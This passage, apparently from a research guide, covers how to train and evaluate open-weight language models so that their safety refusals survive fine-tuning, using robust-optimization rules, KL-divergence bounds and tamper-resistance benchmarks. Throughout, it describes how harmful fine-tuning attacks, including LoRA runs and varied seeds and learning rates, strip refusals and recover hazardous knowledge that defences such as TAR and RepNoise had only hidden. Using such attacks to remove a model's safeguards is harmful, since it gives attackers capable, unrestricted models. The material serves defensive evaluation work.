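where κ is the curvature in the direction that the search found and λmax is the highest curvature in any direction. Finding a direction with a quarter of the highest curvature halves the radius. These formulas hold only over short distances, but they show how a developer can report one radius and train for a much smaller one.

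SAM's search is weak in this sense because it takes a single step, in a direction based on a small batch of text. Watts and colleagues note that, with small batches, SAM is thought to reduce the average curvature more than the highest. That may be enough to withstand changes by customers, who are not aiming for the worst direction, but not changes by attackers.

In Vaccine's experiments, searching for disturbances along the gradient gave better safety and accuracy than choosing them at random. Random disturbances with a variance of 0.005 left 56.0% of answers harmful and cut task accuracy to 73.8%. Gradient disturbances with ρ = 2 left 49.0% harmful and kept accuracy at 93.6%.

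How well Booster's search works depends on the harmful examples that define the simulated step. When Huang and colleagues used 50 examples, 5.1% of the model's answers were harmful after fine-tuning. With 20 examples the share was 54.0%, and with five it was 65.9%, about twice the undefended model's share in their main tests. The step was the same length in every case, but the smaller sets apparently gave a poor estimate of the direction real harmful training would take.

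TAR provides the clearest case because models were trained both with and without one kind of attack in the inner loop. The attack has two stages, one on harmless text and one on hazardous material. After two such attacks, models scored 58.7% on the biology questions when the inner loop had omitted this kind of attack, compared with 29.7% when it had included it. Since guessing scores 25% and the undefended model 70.5%, the omission let the attacks recover about three-quarters of the suppressed knowledge. Both versions simulated 64 steps, so their stated radius was the same.

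The choice of loss can also weaken the search's effect. When the researchers trained TAR to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to raise it sharply in the first few inner steps, and the attacker then recovered. Training to maximize uncertainty in the model's predictions kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack. The researchers also simulated only attacks that train all the weights, and the finished models resisted LoRA attacks less reliably.

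A larger radius does not make up for a poor search. Random perturbations with a variance of 1 reduced Vaccine's harmful answers to 16.6%, but they also reduced task accuracy to 46.6%, no better than guessing between two sentiments. Adding the missing attack to TAR improved protection without any extra inner-loop steps. A developer with more compute available should therefore first try more varied data, learning rates and training methods in the inner loop, and lengthen the loop only when attacks of the current length no longer reveal new failures.

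## Weighing protection against lost helpfulness

A training sweep produces several models, each trained for a different radius, and the developer needs a rule for choosing among them. Up to a point, a larger radius preserves more refusals through heavy fine-tuning, but it often reduces helpfulness. Robust optimization offers several rules, which differ in whether the developer must specify a weight on lost performance, a coverage level, or an acceptable failure rate. Two of them are meant for people who don't know how large the radius should be.

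### What a little more robustness costs

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, complain that the field optimizes robustness without measuring it. Their measure is worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the worst expected cost rises as the assumed set begins to grow. Let C(ρ) be the highest expected cost within radius ρ. For KL divergence and similar smooth distances,

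$$\text{sensitivity}=\lim_{\rho\to0}\frac{C(\rho)-C(0)}{\sqrt{\rho}}$$

For KL this equals √2 times the standard deviation of the cost, because in FRPO's square-root formula the worst expected cost within a small radius ρ exceeds the average by √(2ρ) times the standard deviation. An opponent reaches that worst case by changing each response's probability in proportion to how far its cost is above or below the mean.

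If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, a model that fails 1% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.0995 and a sensitivity of 0.141. Cutting failures to 0.1% lowers the sensitivity only to 0.045. The sensitivity measure also depends on the distance used. For total variation, which adds up the absolute changes in probability, the sensitivity is half the gap between the highest and lowest loss. That is 0.5 for any model that fails sometimes but not always, so this measure cannot rank such models.

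Gotoh and colleagues plot nominal performance against sensitivity for solutions trained at different radii. The resulting curve is close to the best available trade-off, and the decision maker moves along it until further protection would reduce nominal performance too much. For a language model, the natural axes are helpfulness at release and the sensitivity of the failure rate.

Along the first stretch of such a curve, added robustness usually lowers the average reward only slightly. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) explain why in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*. The ordinary solution already maximizes the average reward, so the average is flat around it. A small step of size δ away from that solution lowers the average by an amount proportional to δ², while the variance of the reward falls in proportion to δ. In their portfolio example, with 50 months of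 returns on ten assets, a modest amount of robustness cut the variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. In a model for diagnosing breast cancer, a small amount of robustness improved the average score by 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%.

These figures come from the bootstrap, which resamples the original dataset with replacement, solves the problem again on each new dataset, and records the mean and variance of the reward. For the portfolio problem, choosing by mean reward alone would have selected no robustness. A developer who judged radii only by helpfulness at release would tend to make the same mistake.

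The theory requires a reward that is concave in the quantities being chosen, which rules out neural networks, and it covers only small amounts of robustness. FRPO's mathematics sweep nevertheless showed a similar pattern, with large gains after code training and almost no loss before it. Retraining a language model on dozens of resampled datasets would take too much compute, but a developer can resample the evaluation. The developer fine-tunes each candidate once on every job in the drift sample, then repeatedly draws jobs with replacement and recalculates the failure rates. This shows whether the gap between two candidates could be due to which jobs happened to be sampled. It doesn't capture random variation in training the candidates themselves.

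If protection greatly reduces helpfulness everywhere on the curve, Gotoh and colleagues (2026) suggest changing the system. In their inventory example, a shop that can return unsold goods is less sensitive to errors in its demand forecast. A company that hosts fine-tuning can similarly test each customer's model before serving it, so it needs less durability from training.

### The argument over 95%

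A developer could skip the curve and set the radius to cover 95% of customers' jobs. Gotoh and colleagues criticize this practice in both papers. They call fixed confidence levels "open loop" because they depend on neither the data nor the objective, and they see no reason why 90%, 95% or 99% should lead to good decisions. In the portfolio example, these levels gave solutions at the conservative end of the curve.

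The main argument for a fixed level is that people understand it. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, point out that decision makers then don't have to specify a radius, which is harder to interpret in practice. The level also carries a finite-sample guarantee, provided that future cases resemble past ones. Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2022), in *Robust Conic Satisficing*, prefer to start from a performance target but grant that a set of the right size contains the true distribution with high confidence.

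The criticism is strongest where the level describes statistical error in estimating a distribution, because that error doesn't matter for its own sake. It applies less to a drift sample, where 95% means covering 19 out of 20 customer jobs, which a developer can publish as a promise. But the developer still needs a reason to choose 95% over another level. If the last few jobs drift ten times as far as the rest, covering them may reduce helpfulness more than the added protection is worth, so the developer should compare the helpfulness lost at several levels before committing to one.

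### Starting from an acceptable failure rate

Robust satisficing takes a target as its input and returns the robustness. The word "satisficing" goes back to Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough. The developer names an acceptable failure rate τ for the unmodified model and requires, for every modified model Q,

$$\text{failure rate of }Q\;\le\;\tau+\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi)$$

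Among the models that can meet this condition, the developer picks the one with the smallest slope κ, called its fragility. (This κ is unrelated to the curvature in the discussion of weak searches.) The condition has no radius because it covers every distance, and the permitted failure rate rises steadily with distance.

Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, show what this condition amounts to for a general loss. Let ℓ = 1 − r be the loss on a response with reward r. Moving the KL term to the left, the condition holds for every Q if it holds for the worst one:

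$$\max_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\big\}=\kappa\ln\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,e^{\ell(y)/\kappa}\;\le\;\tau$$

As in the derivation of FRPO, the worst Q multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential, here exp(ℓ/κ), and rescales. Substituting 1 − r for ℓ gives

$$-\kappa\ln\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\,e^{-r(y)/\kappa}\;\ge\;1-\tau$$

The left side is FRPO's robust reward with κ in place of λ. Sabbaghi and colleagues choose λ and train for the highest robust reward they can get. A satisficing developer instead sets the reward at 1 − τ and looks for the smallest λ at which some model reaches it, so the risk parameter becomes an output.

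Take a model that fails 1% of the time, with a target of 5%. Then κ must satisfy

$$\kappa\,\ln\big(0.99+0.01\,e^{1/\kappa}\big)=0.05$$

The left side falls as κ rises, so we can find κ by trial and error. It is about 0.36. The bound at 0.3 nats is 0.05 + 0.36 × 0.3, or about 16%, which is almost exactly the true worst case. The table repeats the calculation for other targets, and its last row gives the exact worst case at each distance.

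| Target τ | Slope κ | Bound at 0.02 nats | Bound at 0.3 nats | Bound at 1 nat | Distance where the bound is exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.78 | 3.6% | 25% | 80% | 0.019 nats |
| 5% | 0.36 | 5.7% | 16% | 41% | 0.24 nats |
| 10% | 0.26 | 10.5% | 18% | 36% | 0.89 nats |
| Exact worst case | | 3.6% | 15.8% | 36% | |

Each target gives a straight line that touches the curve of true worst cases at one distance and lies above it everywhere else, so choosing a target implicitly chooses a radius. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, prove that, under convexity conditions, at least one satisficing solution is also an ordinary robust solution for some radius. Neural networks don't meet those conditions. The result can also fail when the choice is among a few trained models, because the model with the smallest slope may be second-best at every radius.

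For problems where the equivalence holds, Zhao and colleagues interpret κ as how fast the guaranteed failure rate rises as the radius grows. They also derive how fast it rises with the coverage level, which is κ divided by the density of cases at the edge of the set. Suppose κ is 0.36 and raising coverage from 94% to 95% of jobs takes another 0.01 nats. The guaranteed failure rate then rises by about 0.4 points. If going from 98% to 99% takes another 0.1 nats, the rate rises by about 3.6 points. It is therefore reasonable to set the coverage level where jobs are dense, since raising it where they are sparse adds much more to the guaranteed failure rate.

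When failures are rare, a developer should choose τ in percentage points rather than as a percentage of the loss. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) follows the usual advice to set τ a certain percentage above the lowest loss achievable without robustness. Ten per cent above a 1% failure rate is 1.1%, which corresponds to a radius of only about 0.0002 nats. The paper found that satisficing was less sensitive to its setting than robust optimization was to its radius, but it used a different measure of distance, the Wasserstein metric. In the table above, raising τ fivefold raises the matching radius about 46-fold, so the choice of τ still matters a great deal.

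Yan and colleagues extend the method to grouped data, with one slope for changes in the mix of groups and another for changes within them. This suits a safety developer who groups requests by subject, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. A customer's product can attract a different mix of requests than safety training did, and fine-tuning can separately change how the model answers each kind. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) uses the same KL fragility to weight several models when the mix of classes may shift.

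Like FRPO's guarantee, this slope depends only on the released model's own failures, so a developer choosing between finished models should calculate κ from failure rates measured after real fine-tuning.

### When nobody knows the radius

Chassein and Goerigk (2016), in *Compromise Solutions for Robust Combinatorial Optimization with Variable-Sized Uncertainty*, argue that choosing the size of the uncertainty is usually outside a decision maker's expertise. They therefore average over sizes. The compromise solution minimizes

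$$\int w(\rho)\,C(\rho)\,d\rho$$

where w(ρ) is the weight on each radius and, as before, C(ρ) is the solution's worst cost within it. If somebody knows how likely each size is, those probabilities can serve as weights, and a drift sample supplies them directly.

For ellipsoids, the worst-case cost rises linearly with the size of the ellipsoid, so the compromise solution is the robust solution for the weighted average size. With KL, the cost rises with the square root of the radius when the radius is small, so the compromise solution uses a radius below the average. If radii of 0.02 and 0.3 nats are equally likely, their average is 0.16, but averaging the square roots and squaring the result gives about 0.12.

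An average can hide a disaster at a large but uncommon drift. Kurtz and van Parys look at the largest shortfall instead. For each radius, they compare a decision's worst cost with the lowest worst cost that any decision could have achieved, had the decision maker known the radius. They call the gap adversarial regret. Write F(m, ρ) for model m's highest failure rate within ρ, and F*(ρ) for the lowest such rate among the available models. Their method, GARO, chooses the model with the smallest a for which

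$$F(m,\rho)-F^*(\rho)\;\le\;a\qquad\text{for every radius }\rho$$

In the relative version, the limit is a × F*(ρ), so a = 0.5 means that the model's worst failure rate is never more than 50% above the best achievable rate. The guarantee is exact and needs no probabilities, but a may be large, which would mean that no single model does well at every radius.

Ordinary regret can be too optimistic because it compares a decision with the best choice for each outcome, including lucky ones. In an example from Kurtz and van Parys, a company must place a hub near customers whose locations it can only predict. Minimizing ordinary regret gave worse protection than trusting the prediction, at every size of error. GARO's location stayed within 0.046 of the best achievable worst-case cost throughout.

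GARO needs F* at every radius, so a developer would have to train a good model for each one. In practice F* can only be the best result among the models the developer has trained, so the guarantee doesn't cover better models that nobody tried. The guarantee is also uninformative once the radius is large enough for every model to fail completely, because every model then has zero regret.

### Three models compared

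The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains three models, A with no assumed radius, B with a moderate one and C with a large one, then fine-tunes each on a sample of customers' jobs. The table shows each model's helpfulness at release, out of 100, and its highest failure rate on harmful prompts up to each level of drift. Drift is measured in nats per whole response.

| Model | Helpfulness | Failures at release | Small drift (0.05) | Typical drift (0.3) | Large drift (1.0) |
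|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1% | 2% | 12% | 34% |
| B | 88 | 2% | 3% | 8% | 22% |
| C | 80 | 5% | 6% | 9% | 13% |

C fails more often at release, as TAR's refusal-trained model did. Of the customers' jobs, 20% cause small drift, 60% cause typical drift and 20% cause large drift. A fails least at release, so the KL formula would favour it at every radius. The comparison therefore uses the measured rates.

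| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest failure rate with 80% of jobs covered | 12% | 8% | 9% | B |
| Lowest failure rate with 95% of jobs covered | 34% | 22% | 13% | C |
| Frontier: helpfulness paid per point of protection | – | 0.4 | 4 | B |
| Satisficing: slope for τ = 5% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.20 | B |
| Compromise: average over the jobs | 14.4% | 9.8% | 9.2% | C |
| GARO: largest absolute regret, in points | 21 | 9 | 4 | C |
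| GARO: largest relative regret | 162% | 100% | 400% | B |

The frontier row compares how much each model's failure rate rises between release and typical drift: 11 points for A, 6 for B and 4 for C. Moving from A to B costs 2 points of helpfulness and removes 5 points of that rise. Moving from B to C costs 8 and removes 2, which is ten times as expensive per point. (Dividing each rise by √0.3 would turn it into an estimate of sensitivity without changing this comparison.)

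The coverage rules disagree because covering 80% of jobs requires protection only up to typical drift, while covering 95% requires protection beyond it. The choice therefore depends entirely on a coverage level that the developer may have picked out of habit. Satisficing is similarly sensitive to its target. A target of 6% would switch its choice to C, and a target of 3% would rule C out, since C fails 5% of the time before anyone modifies it. The compromise rule puts C first by 0.6 points, but would put B first if large drift made up 10% of jobs and small drift 30%.

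Which shortfalls count as large depends on the version of GARO. C's failure rate is never more than 4 points above the best model's, but at release that gap makes it five times A's. At large drift, B's failure rate is 9 points higher than C's, but only 69% higher in relative terms.

Most of the disagreement is about helpfulness, which only the frontier takes into account. If the developer first requires a helpfulness score of at least 85, C drops out and six of the seven rules choose B. The other rule, relative regret, switches to A. Without C, B has the lowest failure rate at large drift, and A's rate there is only 55% higher, while B still fails twice as often as A at release. Removing a model that relative regret hadn't chosen changed its choice, so a developer who uses this rule should choose the list of candidates carefully.

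For ordinary refusals, a sensible procedure would be to set a minimum for helpfulness, move along the frontier toward more protection until further gains require large losses in helpfulness, and use the other rules to see how much the choice depends on assumptions about drift. Here, this procedure leads to B.

### When some failures are much worse

Every rule above counts failures equally, but working instructions for a biological weapon are worse than an insulting joke. Maintenance engineers have a direct way to handle this. In *Data-driven optimization of processes with degrading equipment*, Wiebe, Cecílio and Misener (2018) choose the size of an uncertainty set for how fast machines wear out. A larger set means more preventive maintenance and fewer breakdowns. They estimate how often machines will fail under each schedule and tune the size to balance the cost of maintenance against the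 cost of breakdowns. Because solving the scheduling problem is slow, they use Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next size to try. A developer who can do only a few training runs could choose radii the same way.

In the three-model example, suppose the developer would give up s points of helpfulness to lower the failure rate, averaged over the jobs, by one percentage point. A is the best choice if s is below about 0.43, and B is best from there up to about 13. Above that, C is best, even though it is 8 points less helpful than B and lowers average failures by only 0.6 points. An s of 13 would be absurdly high for rude jokes, but it may be far too low for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

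If the developer used one radius for every subject, it would have to accept C's loss of helpfulness on all of them for the sake of a few. Zhao and colleagues note that satisficing can give each objective its own target and slope, and then minimize a weighted sum of the slopes. A developer could set a strict target and a heavy weight for weapons, and a looser target and lighter weight for milder harms. If C's 10-point loss relative to A fell only on the 2% of requests closest to weapons research, average helpfulness would drop by 0.2 points. It is an open question whether training can confine the loss that well, because the model uses the same parameters for every subject.

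If the harm is severe, the developer should also publish more than one number. Kurtz and van Parys note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires probability assessments at three levels, and that NASA encourages a full curve of the probability of each level of loss. For model B, the developer could report that the failure rate was at most 3% for the 20% of sampled jobs with the least drift, 8% for the 80% with the least drift, and 22% for all of them. A customer who plans heavy fine-tuning can then see what to expect.

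A larger radius gives only limited protection against catastrophic harms. Cutting failures on one subject from 1% to 0.1%, and the target from 5% to 0.5%, lowers the satisficing bound at 0.3 nats only from 16% to 12%. An attacker with the weights can also go beyond any radius training is likely to cover. For subjects where the harm could be catastrophic, a developer has good reason to train for the larger radius but should not depend on it. Removing the hazardous knowledge from the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, protects against some of the changes that refusals don't survive.

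## Checking the trained model against the chosen radius

Training may have missed some damaging changes within the radius, so the developer has to test the finished model by running fine-tuning jobs that were not used in training and measuring the effects.

### Measuring safety as drift grows

The first check plots two curves, safety and helpfulness, against drift. Sabbaghi and colleagues plotted their models this way, with one point for each finished run. A developer can get several points from each run by saving copies of the model during training. For each copy, the developer measures KL per response and the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful prompts, the refusal rate on harmless prompts, general helpfulness, and the score on the customer's task.

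Suppose the radius is 0.3 nats per response and the developer wants at least 90% refusals inside it. The developer can check this directly on copies that moved less than 0.3 nats, and those close to 0.3 show how far refusals stay above 90% at the edge. The developer should also test copies out to about 0.6 nats, because some customers will exceed the radius. If refusals fall from 92% at the edge to 88% at 0.6 nats, those customers lose little safety, but if refusals fall to 60%, the developer needs to warn those customers.

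The KL formula can also be used to check the measurements. If the released model refuses 95% of the time, no model within 0.6 nats of it can refuse less than about 58% of the time. A lower measured rate means something is wrong with the test. For example, the refusal test may have always taken the most likely token, while the KL measurement used the full distribution.

Zloczower and colleagues saved 21 copies between step 1 and step 3,375, each after about 1.5 times as many steps as the one before. This spacing can catch an early collapse as well as a slow decline. However, a copy saved partway through a long run differs from the result of a short run, because the learning rate follows a schedule set for the full length. The developer should therefore also run some short jobs to completion.

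Harmfulness scores also have to be read alongside capability scores. In one run, a Llama-2 model defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness and from 0.451 to 0.537 in capability, so the attacker ended up with a harmful and useful model. A Qwen3 model with another defence, VAA, peaked at 0.363 in harmfulness and ended at 0.241. Its capability had fallen from 0.455 to 0.255, close to guessing, so the drop in harmfulness is not good evidence of a partial recovery. Comparing the defended model with an undefended copy given the same training shows how much of any difference comes from the defence.

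### One score for the whole run

A model that passes a test such as "still refuses after 500 steps" could fail at step 600. This kind of test also doesn't distinguish a model that failed at step 50 from one that failed at step 450. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a better test from research on adversarial attacks, which is to plot the attack's success against its length and confirm that doubling the length does not increase success.

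Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine the whole course of a run into one number, the tamper resistance integral. Let S(t) be safety and C(t) capability after t steps, both between 0 and 1, and let T be the length of the run. On the 0-to-1 scale of their published scores, the integral is

$$\mathrm{TRI}=\frac1T\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

In the experiments, S is the share of hazardous-biology questions the model gets wrong, and C is its average accuracy on three general tests. Both are measured every 100 steps up to 500. The score is S multiplied by C, so a model scores well only while it is both safe and capable.

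The table applies the formula to three invented models, joining the measurements with straight lines. Each entry is safety times capability.

| Steps | Late collapse | Early collapse | Loss of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 × 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.93 × 0.60 | 0.40 × 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.90 × 0.60 | 0.35 × 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.88 × 0.60 | 0.32 × 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.20 |
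| 400 | 0.85 × 0.60 | 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.20 |
| 500 | 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.30 × 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.20 |
| TRI | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The first two models start and finish with identical scores, so testing only the endpoints would not distinguish them, but the integral is twice as high for the one that resisted longer. The integral does not distinguish the second model from the third, even though the second became harmful and the third became useless. The third result is a success for the defence if the run was an attack, but a failure if it was a customer's job. The developer should therefore publish both curves along with the integral.

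Small differences in the integral mean little. In Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking of eleven models, a Llama-3-8B trained with disturbed internal signals (0.321) outperformed an undefended Llama-3.1-8B (0.316). But halving the batch size in the attack changed the undefended model's score from 0.314 to 0.292, over four times the gap between the two models. TAR came last at 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only 8.3% of four-choice questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%. It must often have failed to give a valid answer, and the safety score counted those failures as safe.

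A developer whose radius ρ is in nats can average S × C over drift from zero to ρ instead of over steps. With an average over steps, a job with a low learning rate would make the model look more durable only because it moved the model less.

### Small changes that reversed the results

The next check is to vary the test. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed why this matters in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which retested two early safeguards, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal signals on harmful prompts resemble random noise.

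The original RepNoise tests always presented the training data in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled it and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. They also repeated three attacks on TAR, two of which had failed completely in the original tests. In the worst of five runs, each of the three raised the model's accuracy on hazardous biology above 60%. The originally reported results were within the range of the new runs, so they were probably accurate but came from runs that happened to favor the defenses.

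If an attack defeats a safeguard on one random seed in five, a developer who runs the attack once has an 80% chance of missing the failure, and one who runs it five times has a 33% chance. The developer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

Switching to a widely used training program with the same nominal settings also made the attacks more consistent, as did slightly changing the learning-rate schedule. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR worked partly by making training unstable in its first few steps, so it offered much less protection when training was stable. Training on data without the hazardous material also largely restored what TAR and RepNoise were supposed to have removed, which suggests that the two methods had only hidden it.

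The test format affected the results even before any fine-tuning. The first public TAR model scored near 25% on hazardous biology in the standard format, but above 45% when the testers used the model's usual chat format and graded its full answers. TAR's developers fixed this in a second version.

Averages can hide failures as well. The original TAR paper reported a mean over 28 attacks, of which only two used LoRA. Both largely defeated the safeguard but barely affected the mean. The developer should report the worst result for attacks and the whole distribution for customers' jobs, where the share of failures matters.

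### TamperBench

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of varied test on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used nine kinds of tampering: six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, and one method that altered internal signals without changing the weights. For each kind of fine-tuning, they made 40 attempts on each model, varying the learning rate across a thousandfold range and the length from 16 to 1,024 steps.

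The main measure is StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. The final figure is the highest score among attempts in which the model loses no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B was one whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%, which would have made it little help to an attacker.

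Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences, with default settings, to each of three models. All 21 resulting models reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious tampering |
|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 0.85 undefended; no effect on the other two models |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
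| CTRL, T-Vaccine | At least 0.70, with MMLU-Pro on the Llama models down from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

The ranking depends on how much lost ability a developer will accept. The TAR model that its developers released did better, with a worst harmfulness score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But before any tampering it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. A low harmfulness score can also reflect a weak model. Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, although they refused about equally often.

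For customers, the results from harmless fine-tuning are more informative. The released model defended with CRL, a method that groups together a model's internal signals for harmful prompts, had an average harm score of 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, versus 0.35 for the undefended model. Both scores come from the most damaging of 40 attempts, so they probably overstate the harm from a typical job. CRL gave no protection against malicious tampering.

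Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, which resembles a careless customer's job. Tuning Booster's settings, including its step length, cut harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version.

Adding two other optimizers to the benchmark's search produced no stronger attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. A developer with limited compute should therefore vary the data, learning rates and seeds before trying different optimizers.

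### Claimed and confirmed resistance

The third check is to have someone else repeat the test. Casper and colleagues report that papers on defences often claim resistance to adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best defences withstood only several hundred steps in outside tests.

Part of this gap may come from differing units. In batches of 64, 10,000 examples make about 156 steps, while in batches of 8 they make 1,250, so a claim stated in examples can be consistent with a finding stated in steps. But retests of TAR show that the gap can be real. Tamirisa and colleagues called TAR the first method to be robust under the testing they considered, and according to Qi and colleagues, the original paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues largely recovered the hazardous knowledge with runs of 1,000 steps.

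Outside testers bring different code, data and habits, and they have less reason to stop when the results look good. They should first repeat the developer's own test, then choose new jobs within the same radius. If the model's weights will be open, this testing has to happen before release. Such testing is rare even inside companies. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

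### Signs of a wrong radius

| What the tests show | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals fall beyond ρ, at a drift that ordinary jobs reach | Radius too small | Train with a larger radius |
| Refusals fall inside ρ | Training search too weak | Simulate more varied modifications |
| The model is less helpful, refuses harmless requests or cannot learn harmless tasks | Radius too large | Train with a smaller radius |
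| Refusals survive random noise but not fine-tuning | Wrong unit | Measure KL on harmful prompts and set the radius again |

The first two cases differ in where the failure happens. Suppose the developer chose a radius of 0.3 nats, refusals drop below the target at 0.4 nats, and one customer in ten drifts that far. The training worked within the chosen radius, but the radius was too small. If refusals instead drop below the target at 0.15 nats, inside the radius, the developer should improve the training search first. FRPO has no search to strengthen, so a failure inside the radius more likely means that λ corresponded to a smaller radius than intended, or that the average over prompts hid a weakness on one subject.

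TAR's second public model showed clear signs of too much protection. It often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and it scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. It also answered other kinds of harmful request more often, with the rate on one test rising from 4.3% to 18.8%. Before reducing the radius, a developer should compare the model with one trained on the same data at ρ = 0, since the training data or the method may have caused the damage. Other settings matter too, since the loss of general ability shrank in five of six cases when Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR.

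Shiromani's measurements suggest that a noise test is inadequate even when the noise is made more realistic. In the most demanding comparison, the noise changed every weight by exactly as much as real training had, and only the signs were random. Updates from preference optimization still moved the outputs 489 to 9,844 times as much as the noise did, measured by KL divergence. For supervised fine-tuning, the factor was about 3. The damage depends on how the changes to different weights combine, so a developer has to test with real training runs.

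### Wording the claim

Qi and colleagues compare a durability claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that the safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It makes no promise about other tools or a longer attempt, and buyers still find it useful. A developer's claim should similarly state the unit, the radius, the range of modifications tested and what lies outside it. With invented figures, it could read:

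> We ran 299 fine-tuning jobs on this model, drawn at random from our customers' 2026 records in proportion to use. Each job trained all the weights or used LoRA, for up to 5,000 steps. On 1,000 harmful prompts, every resulting model stayed within 0.3 nats per response of the released model and refused at least 90% of the time. We did not test larger changes, tampering without fine-tuning, or deliberate attempts to remove refusals, which we expect to succeed.

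If the jobs were independent draws, the developer can add, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of such jobs leave refusals at 90% or higher on those prompts. This result describes customers' jobs, not the worst case. If the released model refused 95% of the time, the KL formula guarantees a refusal rate of only about 71% for every model within 0.3 nats. The developer can publish both figures if it labels them clearly, and it should name any outside group that repeated the test.

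Developers can easily leave out what they did not test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete form of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with much less effort. A developer who has tested only fine-tuning should therefore claim only "resistance to fine-tuning" within the stated radius, because "tamper-resistant" would suggest that the model withstands those other methods too.
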